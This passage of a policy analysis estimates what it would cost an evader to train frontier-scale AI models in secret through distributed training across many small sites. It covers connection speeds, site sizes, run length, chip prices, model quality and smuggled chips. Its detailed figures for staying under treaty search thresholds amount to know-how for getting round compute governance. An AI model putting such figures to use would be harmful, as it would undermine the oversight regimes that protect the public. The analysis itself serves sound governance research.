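Rahman chose 100 megabits per second as a deliberately difficult condition. The table shows the cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP at other speeds.

| Connection per site | Sites | η | Upfront bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | 0.42 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 megabits per second | 168 | 0.15 | $119 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | 0.37 | $31 million |
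| 300 megabits per second | 23 | 0.54 | $19 million |
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | 0.82 | $13 million |

Raising the connection speed from 10 megabits to 1 gigabit per second cuts the hardware cost by a factor of more than 200, and most of that reduction comes below 100 megabits. At 10 megabits the sites again have to share copies of the model, and the totals imply that their chips are idle about 99% of the time. Above 100 megabits the savings are smaller and come mainly from the higher η. With a gigabit connection, the evader pays only about 30% more than it would for a single cluster.

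Ordinary broadband is fast enough to avoid the highest of these costs. Rahman cites average speeds, as of April 2026, of 310 megabits per second down and 57 up in the United States, and 207 down and 47 up in China. The simulator gives a cost of $31 million at the American speeds and $34 million at the Chinese ones. Network latency makes no real difference, because each exchange of updates takes far longer than a signal's round trip.

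Each site in the 10^25 FLOP network contains about $900,000 of hardware, and Rahman points out that a better-than-average internet connection costs a negligible amount by comparison. A well-funded evader would therefore probably pay closer to the $13 million figure for 10^25 FLOP than to the $31 million in Rahman's headline results.

The effect is much larger at 10^26 FLOP. Parshall corrected the search, applied the penalty for averaging only to the part of a model's loss that training can reduce, and reran the simulator with gigabit connections. The run then needed 298 treaty-compliant sites, compared with 4,706 in Rahman's results. At Rahman's price of $25,000 per H100, with the same multipliers, these sites would cost about $240 million, a sixteenth of the original figure. Most of this reduction is probably due to the faster connections, because at 10^25 FLOP, when both use the same connection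 speed, the corrected simulator gives 15 sites and Rahman's results give 16.

Even so, the cost eventually rises steeply again. Parshall finds that an evader would need 33,838 sites for a 10^27 FLOP training run, which would cost around $27 billion at the same prices. A single cluster of about 20,000 H100s could complete the same run in two years for roughly $1 billion.

The size of the sites matters as much as their connections. No law in force limits the size of a site, so a company that wanted to evade California's or the EU's rules today could use larger ones, limited only by its fear of discovery. In Parshall's results, a company could reach 10^26 FLOP with 19 sites of 128 chips each, for about $120 million in hardware, or with a single site of 2,048 chips, for about $100 million. A site of 128 chips is only slightly above the size at which the treaty's drafters think a search may become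 quite difficult.

Rahman's $3.8 billion estimate combines California's threshold for models with a hardware registration threshold that California does not have. It is best read as the cost of 10^26 FLOP under the draft treaty with poor connections. Under California's current law, $100 million to $250 million is a more reasonable range for a developer with two years available.

### How long can the run last?

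All of these figures depend on the evader being willing to train for two years. Halving the length of a run at least doubles the number of chips it needs, so the time limit largely determines the hardware cost.

Rahman takes the limit from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues' *The longest training run* (2022). They consider a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier leaves more time for training but means buying worse chips. If performance per dollar grows at a constant rate g, the total computing from a run of length L ending on that date is proportional to L × e^(−gL), because each extra year of training means buying chips that are a year older. This is greatest when L = 1/g, so a longer run would do less computing than one that started later on better chips.

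Better algorithms and growing budgets reward waiting in the same way, so their growth rates are added to that of hardware:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The terms g_H, g_S and g_I are the continuous growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software and spending. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. For today's conditions, Rahman uses yearly multiples of 1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for spending. Their logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67, so T is 0.375 years, or about four and a half months.

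The draft treaty is meant to slow all three. After corresponding with its drafters, Rahman assumes that hardware would still improve by 6% a year, software by 50%, and that spending would grow by 3%. The logarithms now add up to only 0.49, so T rises to 2.03 years, or 740 days. (Adding the percentages themselves would give about 620 days, so the logarithms make a noticeable difference.)

Most of that 0.49 comes from software, which is also the hardest of the three to predict. If the treaty held algorithmic progress to 25% a year, the limit would rise to 3.2 years and the evader would need over a third less hardware. A treaty that worked well would thus make evasion cheaper in one respect, because the evader would have less need to finish quickly. Rahman notes, however, that every additional month gives inspectors and informers another chance to expose the operation.

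The 740-day limit makes sense only under such a treaty. Someone evading today's laws would be competing with companies that train openly at full speed, so a model that took two years to train would probably be obsolete by the time it was finished. If the run had to finish in four and a half months, the evader would need at least 5.4 times as much hardware, and the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run would rise from $31 million to more than $165 million.

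Even that is too low, because if the size of each site is fixed, using 5.4 times as many chips means using about 184 sites instead of 34, and η would fall. Interpolating between the site counts in Rahman's results suggests that, to compensate, the evader would need nearly 400 sites and roughly $300 million. The larger sites that current law permits would again reduce the loss. Nineteen sites of 128 chips could produce 10^26 FLOP in two years for $120 million, so a run of four and a half months would cost at least $660 million.

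Rahman's argument that shorter runs would not change the conclusion holds only for the larger networks, because it relies on the networks in the results exceeding the relevant thresholds by wide margins even in six months. The $31 million network would perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in that time, which is below the EU's threshold. The $441 million network would perform about 6 × 10^25, which is well above the EU's threshold but below California's.

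A limit of four and a half months may also be too short. The calculation assumes that a developer buys all its chips at the start, so it cannot benefit if its budget grows later. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps buying chips during the run. With their original growth rates from 2022, this lengthened the limit from 6.5 months to 10.2. Epoch AI leaves out budget growth for the same reason. Using more recent figures for hardware and software, it estimates a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14. An evader with 8.6 months would need at least 2.8 times the hardware of a two-year run, or $87 million for 10^25 FLOP. Training runs at the leading companies have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027.

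### What the hardware is worth afterwards

The costs given so far are purchase prices, but chips still have value when a run ends. Cottier and colleagues distinguish the cost of acquiring hardware from its amortised cost, which is the value the hardware loses during the run. The acquisition cost is usually much higher. For GPT-4, they estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortised cost was $40 million, including energy.

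They assume that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear. An evader's $31 million network would then lose about half its value, or about $15 million, in 740 days. A run of four and a half months with 5.4 times as many chips would require $165 million of hardware, but that hardware would lose only about 11% of its value, or about $19 million. A tight deadline therefore greatly increases the capital an evader must raise, but adds little to the eventual cost if the evader can resell or reuse the chips.

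A compliant developer can count on reselling its chips, and many avoid buying them at all by renting. For an evader the resale value is doubtful, particularly under a treaty that requires chips to be registered, so the purchase price is the safer measure of what it puts at risk. This widens the cost gap between evaders and compliant developers. At the utilisation assumed here, a 10^25 FLOP run in one cluster takes about 3.5 million H100-hours. Renters paid an average of $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which puts the run at about $10 million. A compliant developer would pay much the same whether it rented a few hundred chips for two years or several thousand for a few months. An evader that buys its chips has to spend more up front to finish sooner.

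### Chip prices in late 2026

Rahman assumes that an H100 costs $25,000, the related GH200 (in the 10^25 bill) $28,000, and the older A100 (in the Llama bill) $7,000. Nvidia does not publish list prices for these chips, so the assumed prices can only be compared with dealers' quotes.

H100s appear to cost more than Rahman assumes. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a survey of price quotes updated to October 2026, gives $27,000 to $40,000 for a single chip. The cloud-cost company CloudZero prices a new one at about $31,000. If the total cost rose in proportion, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost $2 million instead of $1.6 million, and one of 10^26 FLOP would cost $4.7 billion instead of $3.8 billion.

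Large models are trained on complete servers, so server prices are a better guide than chip prices. CloudZero puts a new server with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000, typically $285,000. Rahman's assumptions imply $328,000, because the multiplier of 1.64 more than offsets the low chip price. That multiplier is based on chips from before the H100, and the quotes for late 2026 suggest one closer to 1.15.

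The allowance for networking is also generous, because it comes from a design that links many servers in one building, while a site with 16 chips has only two servers to connect. Two servers at the typical price cost $570,000, compared with the $807,000 per site in Rahman's H100 bills. The treaty's drafters put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. On this basis, the bill for 10^24 FLOP would fall to between $1.1 million and $1.4 million, depending on how much networking the sites need, and the bill for 10^26 FLOP would fall to between $2.7 billion and $3.3 billion.

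The other two chips have probably become more expensive than Rahman assumes. Among the quotes, the H200 is the closest match for the GH200 because it has the same type of processor. A complete system with eight H200s costs roughly $400,000 to $500,000, according to IntuitionLabs, while Rahman's figures imply $367,000 for eight GH200s. The higher price would raise the hardware cost of the 10^25 run to between $33 million and $42 million.

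The price of the A100 is the most doubtful. IntuitionLabs reports $15,000 to $17,000 for the 80-gigabyte version that Rahman has in mind, more than twice the assumed $7,000. At that price the Llama bill would rise from $441 million to about $1 billion. Used chips are cheaper, and $7,000 looks like a second-hand price. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found refurbished A100s with half the memory for about $7,800, but warns that such asking prices are a poor guide to the market as a whole. Buying 31,250 of them at that price seems implausible, especially given the rise in black-market prices. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that A100 servers on China's black market had tripled in price by June 2026.

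Apart from the A100, then, current prices change the bills by about a third in either direction, much less than bandwidth, site size and time do. The trend in prices may matter more than their level. The 28% annual loss of value reflects analysts' long-held expectation that older chips would become steadily cheaper as new ones arrived. In 2026, however, rents rose. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers had by spring booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. One index of H100 rents stood at $2.82 an hour in October, up from $2.37 in May 2025, although the chip had been on sale for four years. As long as the shortage lasts, an evader cannot expect to save money by waiting, but the chips it already owns will keep more of their value.

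## How capable a model would that money buy?

Crossing a training threshold is easier than getting the capability the threshold stands for. The $3.8 billion network, the most expensive in Rahman's results, performs about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, well above California's threshold. Losses from distribution reduce this to a local-equivalent compute of 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. But the network's sites are too small to hold a model of the right size for that much compute. The model they can hold is only as good as one that a well-planned run in a single cluster could produce with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This quality-adjusted compute is about a fifth of the local-equivalent figure.

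### Why small sites lead to undersized models

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the best split by training many models of different sizes and fitting a formula to their losses:

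L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other constants come from the fit, with both exponents around 0.3. A larger model reduces the second term, and more data reduces the third. As C increases, the loss is lowest when model size and data grow at about the same rate, so a hundred times as much compute calls for a model about ten times as large and about ten times as much text. This rule is called Chinchilla scaling, after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues used to test it. Chinchilla beat a model four times its size that was trained with about the same compute on much less text.

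Rahman's figures imply an optimum of about 26 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the best model has about 80 billion parameters for 10^24 FLOP and about 800 billion for 10^26 FLOP.

An evader can't follow the rule because its sites have too little memory. In ordinary DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model, along with its gradients and the running averages that the training method keeps for each parameter. Together these take roughly 14 to 16 bytes per parameter in Rahman's results. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so they can train a model of at most 91 billion parameters. The limit is 160 billion for sixteen GH200s and 250 billion for 50 of the older A100s, which have more memory relative to their speed.

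The smallest run loses almost nothing, because a 91-billion-parameter model is about the right size for 10^24 FLOP. An evader with a larger budget cannot make the model larger, so the extra computing goes to training it on more text, which is called overtraining. The $31 million network for 10^25 FLOP trains a 160-billion-parameter model on about 29 trillion tokens, or 180 per parameter, which is seven times the optimum.

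The quality factor χ expresses the effect of overtraining as lost compute. Rahman takes the loss that Chinchilla scaling predicts for the undersized model and finds the smallest compute budget that could reach the same loss with the best split between model size and training data. For the $31 million network, that is 62.5% of the original compute budget, so χ is 0.625. Multiplying the network's local-equivalent compute by χ gives a quality-adjusted compute of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The network exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but its model is only as good as one that a compliant developer could train while staying below that threshold.

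### The price of useful compute

To get one FLOP of quality-adjusted compute, an evader must perform 1/(η × χ) operations. The table gives this multiplier for each of Rahman's networks, along with the amount of text that the model sizes and operation counts imply.

| Target | Hardware bill | Parameters | Tokens | χ | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | 1/(η × χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's ban, 10^24 | $1.6 million | 91 billion | 3 trillion | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 |
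| DeepSeek-V3 | $6.3 million | 160 billion | 6 trillion | 0.96 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 |
| EU threshold, 10^25 | $31 million | 160 billion | 29 trillion | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | $91 million | 160 billion | 85 trillion | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | $441 million | 250 billion | 166 trillion | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | $2.3 billion | 180 billion | 144 trillion | 0.29 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 8 |
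| California threshold, 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 180 billion | 235 trillion | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 12 |

The multiplier drops in the last two rows, where sites work in pairs and η is higher. But it measures only operations, so it excludes the idle chips that account for most of the cost in those rows. A single cluster with about $21 million of hardware could perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, so the $3.8 billion network costs about 180 times as much for an equally good model.

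Beyond the first few million dollars, spending more adds little quality-adjusted compute. Raising spending from $31 million to $91 million increases it by only about a fifth, and raising it from $2.3 billion to $3.8 billion adds about a tenth. The full $3.8 billion buys roughly the compute that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

This flattening is partly due to how Rahman set the targets. The simulator looked for the cheapest network that would reach a given local-equivalent compute, and small models are often easier to synchronise. Two of Rahman's networks for 10^25 FLOP show how much this can reduce quality. With connections of 300 megabits per second, the cheapest choice is a 91-billion-parameter model with a quality-adjusted compute of 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. With connections of only 10 megabits per second, the sites have to work in pairs, and they train a 310-billion-parameter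 model with a quality-adjusted compute of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. An evader that cared about quality would pay for more memory, or split the model among more sites, well before spending billions on an undersized model.

The flattening also depends on the draft treaty's limit on the size of a site. At the same memory per parameter, a site with 128 H100s could train a model of about 730 billion parameters, close to the ideal size for 10^26 FLOP. The 19-site network that would evade California's law for about $120 million would therefore lose very little to overtraining. Small sites help a regulator by lowering both η and χ, but only where a registration threshold forces the evader to use them.

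### Is the quality factor too harsh?

Rahman argues that χ exaggerates the harm of moderate overtraining. Most developers overtrain on purpose because a smaller model costs less to run, and the compute used to run a model over its lifetime is typically within a factor of ten of the compute used to train it. A developer can also make up for some missing training by letting the model compute for longer on each question. This argument works well for the 10^25 network, whose sevenfold overtraining is within normal practice. An evader might also prefer a small model, since it would have to run the model on whatever hardware it could keep. But lower running costs do not make a model better at predicting text, and it is hard to see why anyone would choose the 51-fold overtraining of the $3.8 billion run.

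Rahman's way of combining the two factors is probably also too harsh. The overtraining ratios in the results count every token the network processes, although η already discounts much of that work. Counting only the effective share would reduce the overtraining in the last row from 51-fold to about 20-fold. Rahman's GPT-4 network has about that ratio and a χ of 0.37. With this χ, the $3.8 billion network would have a multiplier of 7 and a quality-adjusted compute of about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is higher than Rahman's figure but still far below 10^26.

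Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the scaling law to models that used at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the largest networks here perform about 400 times as many operations. So the resulting models could be better or worse than χ suggests, as Rahman accepts.

Rahman assumes that fresh text never runs out, which clearly favours the evader. Rahman puts the upper end of the requirement at tens of trillions of unique tokens, already more than anyone has gathered from the open web, but the model sizes in the results imply up to 235 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion. An evader with that much text would have to go through it 16 times. Rahman expects repetition to reduce quality only moderately. That seems reasonable for the $31 million run, which would need two passes to reach 29 trillion tokens, but optimistic for 16 passes. The data shortage is another consequence of small models, because a model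 of the ideal size for 10^26 FLOP would need only about 21 trillion tokens.

Rahman's calculation also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token and so get more capability from the same compute. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. But these models also need more memory, which small sites lack. At 14 bytes per parameter, training DeepSeek-V3 would take over nine terabytes, more than seven times what 16 H100s have. The $6.3 million network matches DeepSeek-V3's training compute but would probably produce a worse model.

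### Comparison with the current frontier

Under the conditions Rahman assumes, the compute figures do not support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is five times the local-equivalent compute of the $3.8 billion network and about 24 times its quality-adjusted compute. Frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a 24-fold gap is equivalent to roughly two years of growth.

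Grok 4 dates from 2025. Developers seldom reveal how much compute they use, so estimates for the largest models of 2026 are only informal guesses. A forum commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* suggested about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which would widen the gap to nearly 50-fold.

Newer evidence points the other way. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). They include models that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" still allows the strongest models to have used more, and guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0.

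McCandlish's statement means that an evader would be less far behind in compute. Some recent frontier models used less than five times the quality-adjusted compute of Rahman's most expensive network, and a network of larger sites could match them for far less money. The statement also implies that California's threshold is less closely linked to the capability it was meant to represent. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected from past trends that there would be about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but several companies have evidently found other ways to improve their models.

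An evader could match the size of Anthropic's training runs and still get a weaker model. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. Finding such algorithms takes a lot of computing that isn't counted in the total for a finished model. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably served customers, but the sum is still a reason not to treat the cost of the final run as the full cost of developing the model.

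Existing distributed models are far behind the best models, mainly because they are small. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI estimates that Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 would score about 98. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from the same period, used a similar amount of compute and has a similar score. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that INTELLECT-1's low score is due more to its small compute budget than to the distance between its training sites.

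### Better algorithms

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. This range is so wide that it affects an evader's prospects more than any uncertainty about η or χ. If the frontier stood still, better algorithms would close a 24-fold gap in about three years at the lower rate and nine months at the higher one.

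Under a disclosure rule, the leading companies keep developing models with the same advances and more chips, so the evader falls behind unless it also spends more. An effective ban would stop the large training runs, and an evader with improving algorithms could then catch up with the last models built before the ban and eventually overtake them.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes two ways this progress would undermine a threshold. Developers in monitored data centres could train dangerous models while staying under the permitted compute, so the threshold would have to be lowered. Eventually, a small unmonitored cluster would also be enough to train such models, without distributed training. Even at the lower rate, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen about 60-fold between its release in March 2023 and December 2026, to roughly 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. By the treaty drafters'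 reckoning, a single unregistered site with 16 H100s could do that much computation in about eight months.

That calculation assumes that algorithmic gains help small runs as much as large ones, which is doubtful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little at small scale and more as training compute grows. In an example with invented numbers, mixtures of experts might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Rates of progress measured on the largest models would then overstate how much the same innovations help an evader, who would have too little memory to use some of them at all.

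### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Pretraining no longer determines a model's capability as closely as it once did. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came from an unusually large pretraining run but was widely seen as a disappointment, and it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* says only that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which does not prove that reinforcement learning caused it. Kaplan, Anthropic's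 chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that a model's pretraining loss, the quantity that χ is based on, doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

This helps an evader because distant sites can generate a model's practice attempts on their own, as they did for INTELLECT-2. Epoch AI reports that generating attempts in that run used four times as much compute as the training itself.

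Suppose that four-fifths of the computing goes into attempts, with no loss from distribution, and that the remaining fifth has the η of 0.37 that Rahman gives for 34 sites. By this rough calculation, the evader needs about 1.3 times as much computing as a single cluster, instead of 2.7 times. The evader could avoid that loss by doing all the updates at one site, if the model fits there.

The main burden on the network is sending the updated model to every site. At one byte per parameter, a 160-billion-parameter model takes about three and a half hours to download at 100 megabits per second, or about 20 minutes at a gigabit. The chips can keep generating attempts during the download, but with the slower connection those attempts soon come from a badly outdated model. INTELLECT-2 was a fifth of that size, and Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster. So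 nobody has yet shown that the method works across distant sites with a model near the frontier.

An evader could also skip pretraining and start from an open model, as Prime Intellect did. Barnett puts the weights of the best open models at around one terabyte, which just fits into the memory of 16 H100s. A site of that size could run such a model and generate attempts with it, but could not hold everything needed to update all of its parameters. The draft treaty's lower limit for further training, 10^23 FLOP, covers this route, but a single unregistered site running at the drafters' assumed speed would pass that limit in about ten weeks. Passing it would take longer in practice, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. The evader would still not need hundreds of sites or billions of dollars.

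### Would a halt on research slow this down?

The draft treaty would restrict research as well as training, including research on distributed training itself. Barnett thinks governments would need a restriction like this to hold back AI for more than a few months. Rahman assumes that algorithms would improve by 50% a year under the treaty. At that rate, a 24-fold gap would take nearly eight years to close, compared with three years if algorithms improved threefold annually. Even a partly effective halt to research would therefore cause a long delay.

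DiLoCo, its successors and the methods behind INTELLECT-2 are already public, so a halt would leave an evader with everything assumed in the estimates above. It would mainly deny the evader later improvements, including any that make averaging over hundreds of sites less wasteful.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. However, researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. But few people can currently advance the frontier, and a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would struggle to hide their disappearance.

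That advantage lasts only as long as progress depends on human researchers. McCandlish expects algorithms to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. The regime Barnett describes would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that these are not dangerous enough to restrict. If such models can already find better training methods, an evader could run them on some of its chips to do research before starting its main training run, and interviews with scientists would not reveal this work.

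## Could an evader get the chips, and what else would it have to pay for?

The hardware bills above hold only if an evader can buy all the chips it needs at ordinary prices. A company that wants to escape the EU's or California's rules realistically can, because neither law limits who may own AI chips. It could buy 544 of them openly. A buyer is less likely to manage this under export controls, or under a treaty whose enforcers watch chip sales. The best evidence on such buyers comes from China, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips there since October 2022.

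### How many chips did smugglers bring into China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rented in other countries.

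Epoch AI estimated how many chips have been smuggled into China both from the supply side, where chips leave the legal supply chain abroad, and from the demand side, where Chinese buyers acquire them. For the supply side, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, though the indictment states explicitly only that $510 million of it reached China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court.

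Epoch AI therefore discounts the list, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about 25% of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. A rough version of the calculation is to count three-quarters of the Supermicro case, half of the Megaspeed case and all of the other cases, then subtract a fifth for inaccurate reports. That leaves about 153,000 H100-equivalents, and dividing by the 25% detection rate gives 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, since the same 153,000 would imply a total of 1.5 million at a rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%.

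On the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI assumed each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without going through these sellers. The result was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Both draw on the same few investigations, and some chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI also averages random draws from the two results, which makes the combined range narrower than either. Averaging does not cancel errors that affect both methods, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the combined range.

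*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and possibly anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000, but it used CNAS's assumptions about sellers, so the two estimates are not fully independent. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips for 2025, so smuggling seems to have grown even as controls tightened.

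### What restricted buyers pay

Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though some deals fall outside that range. One trader sold about 2,000 chips worth $50 million for $103 million, or 2.1 times their original price, while another sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million, or 1.3 times. In a third deal, a broker handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. That is $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, or about a fifth more than Rahman allows. The order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, and it contained more chips than Rahman's networks for 10^25 FLOP or for matching GPT-4 would need.

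Premiums rose steeply in 2026, at least for the newest hardware. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported in June that the price of Nvidia's DGX B300 server had more than doubled in six months, from a starting price of 4 million yuan (about $550,000). According to 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), the server at that point cost over $1.1 million in China and about $400,000 in the United States. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that by late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, or five to six times the American price.

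One reason for the last jump was an American rule of 16 November that stopped Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres, a practice that had generally been legal. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went on sale after the rule. They seem to have sold out quickly. A week later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reported a price of $3 million, but it also quoted a Shenzhen dealer who said that B300 servers were out of stock and that buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or A100s. The price of renting a B300 had risen by nearly 10% in China since mid-November, while in the United States it had fallen by about 7% since October.

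The figure of five to six times is therefore an asking price for a scarce product that an evader would not need. Rahman's networks use older chips, for which the premium appears much smaller. James reported in June that A100 servers in China were selling for up to $82,000. If such a server holds eight chips, that is about $10,000 per chip, slightly less than the $11,500 that Rahman's assumptions imply for an A100 and its share of a server. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each.

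At 1.5 to 2 times the ordinary price, the $31 million network for 10^25 FLOP would cost $46 million to $61 million. At five to six times, it would cost $155 million to $185 million. The evaders considered here could afford even that.

### Why smuggling is easier than secret training

The Chinese market shows that determined buyers will pay large premiums for hundreds of thousands of restricted chips. It is weaker evidence that an evader could use such chips in secret. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China. Once the chips cross the border, their owner can install them in an ordinary data centre, with fast links and a normal staff, and can openly resell them later. A smuggler has to hide a shipment for a few weeks, while an evader under the draft treaty would have to hide dozens of working sites for up to two years.

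Legal risk would also affect supply. Chinese dealers advertise on public marketplaces, which is how reporters and CNAS counted them. Dealers in a country that enforced a treaty would themselves be breaking the law, so there would probably be fewer of them, and they would charge more. Smugglers also depend on diverting chips from a large legal trade. If a treaty sent all new chips to monitored facilities, an evader would have to rely mostly on chips sold before it took effect.

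Late detection of smuggling is also more damaging to an evader than to a smuggler's other customers. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier deals, which is one reason it assumes a fairly high detection rate. In October 2026, for example, American authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. By the time of such an arrest, a smuggling ring's customers may have had their chips for a year or more and may be beyond the reach of American law. But if the discovery came during a secret training run, it could lead inspectors to the sites.

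### What a state could set aside before a treaty

A government that expected a treaty could stockpile chips before it took effect. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, examined this possibility in July 2026 in a supplement to *AI 2040*, its scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superhuman AI. The group estimates that China, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that both governments act competently.

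In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. At the end of 2025, when the world had roughly 22 million, the same shares would have been 22,000 to 310,000.

The smuggling estimate, 3% of the world's stock, is above this range. Both estimates can be right, because smuggling has left plenty of evidence in indictments and press reports, and American enforcement against it has been weak. CNAS calculated that three reported smuggling cases probably made $140 million in profit, more than twice the annual enforcement budget of the agency responsible for export controls. The diversion estimate is also largely a matter of judgement. Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, says in *Plan A* that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they still have "substantial uncertainty".

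The table compares the size of each network with the estimated number of smuggled chips. The rows marked "fast connections" use Parshall's corrected simulation, and the rest are Rahman's.

| Target | H100-equivalents needed | Share of the 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's ban, 10^24 | 32 | 0.005% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 112 | 0.02% |
| EU threshold, 10^25 | 544 | 0.08% |
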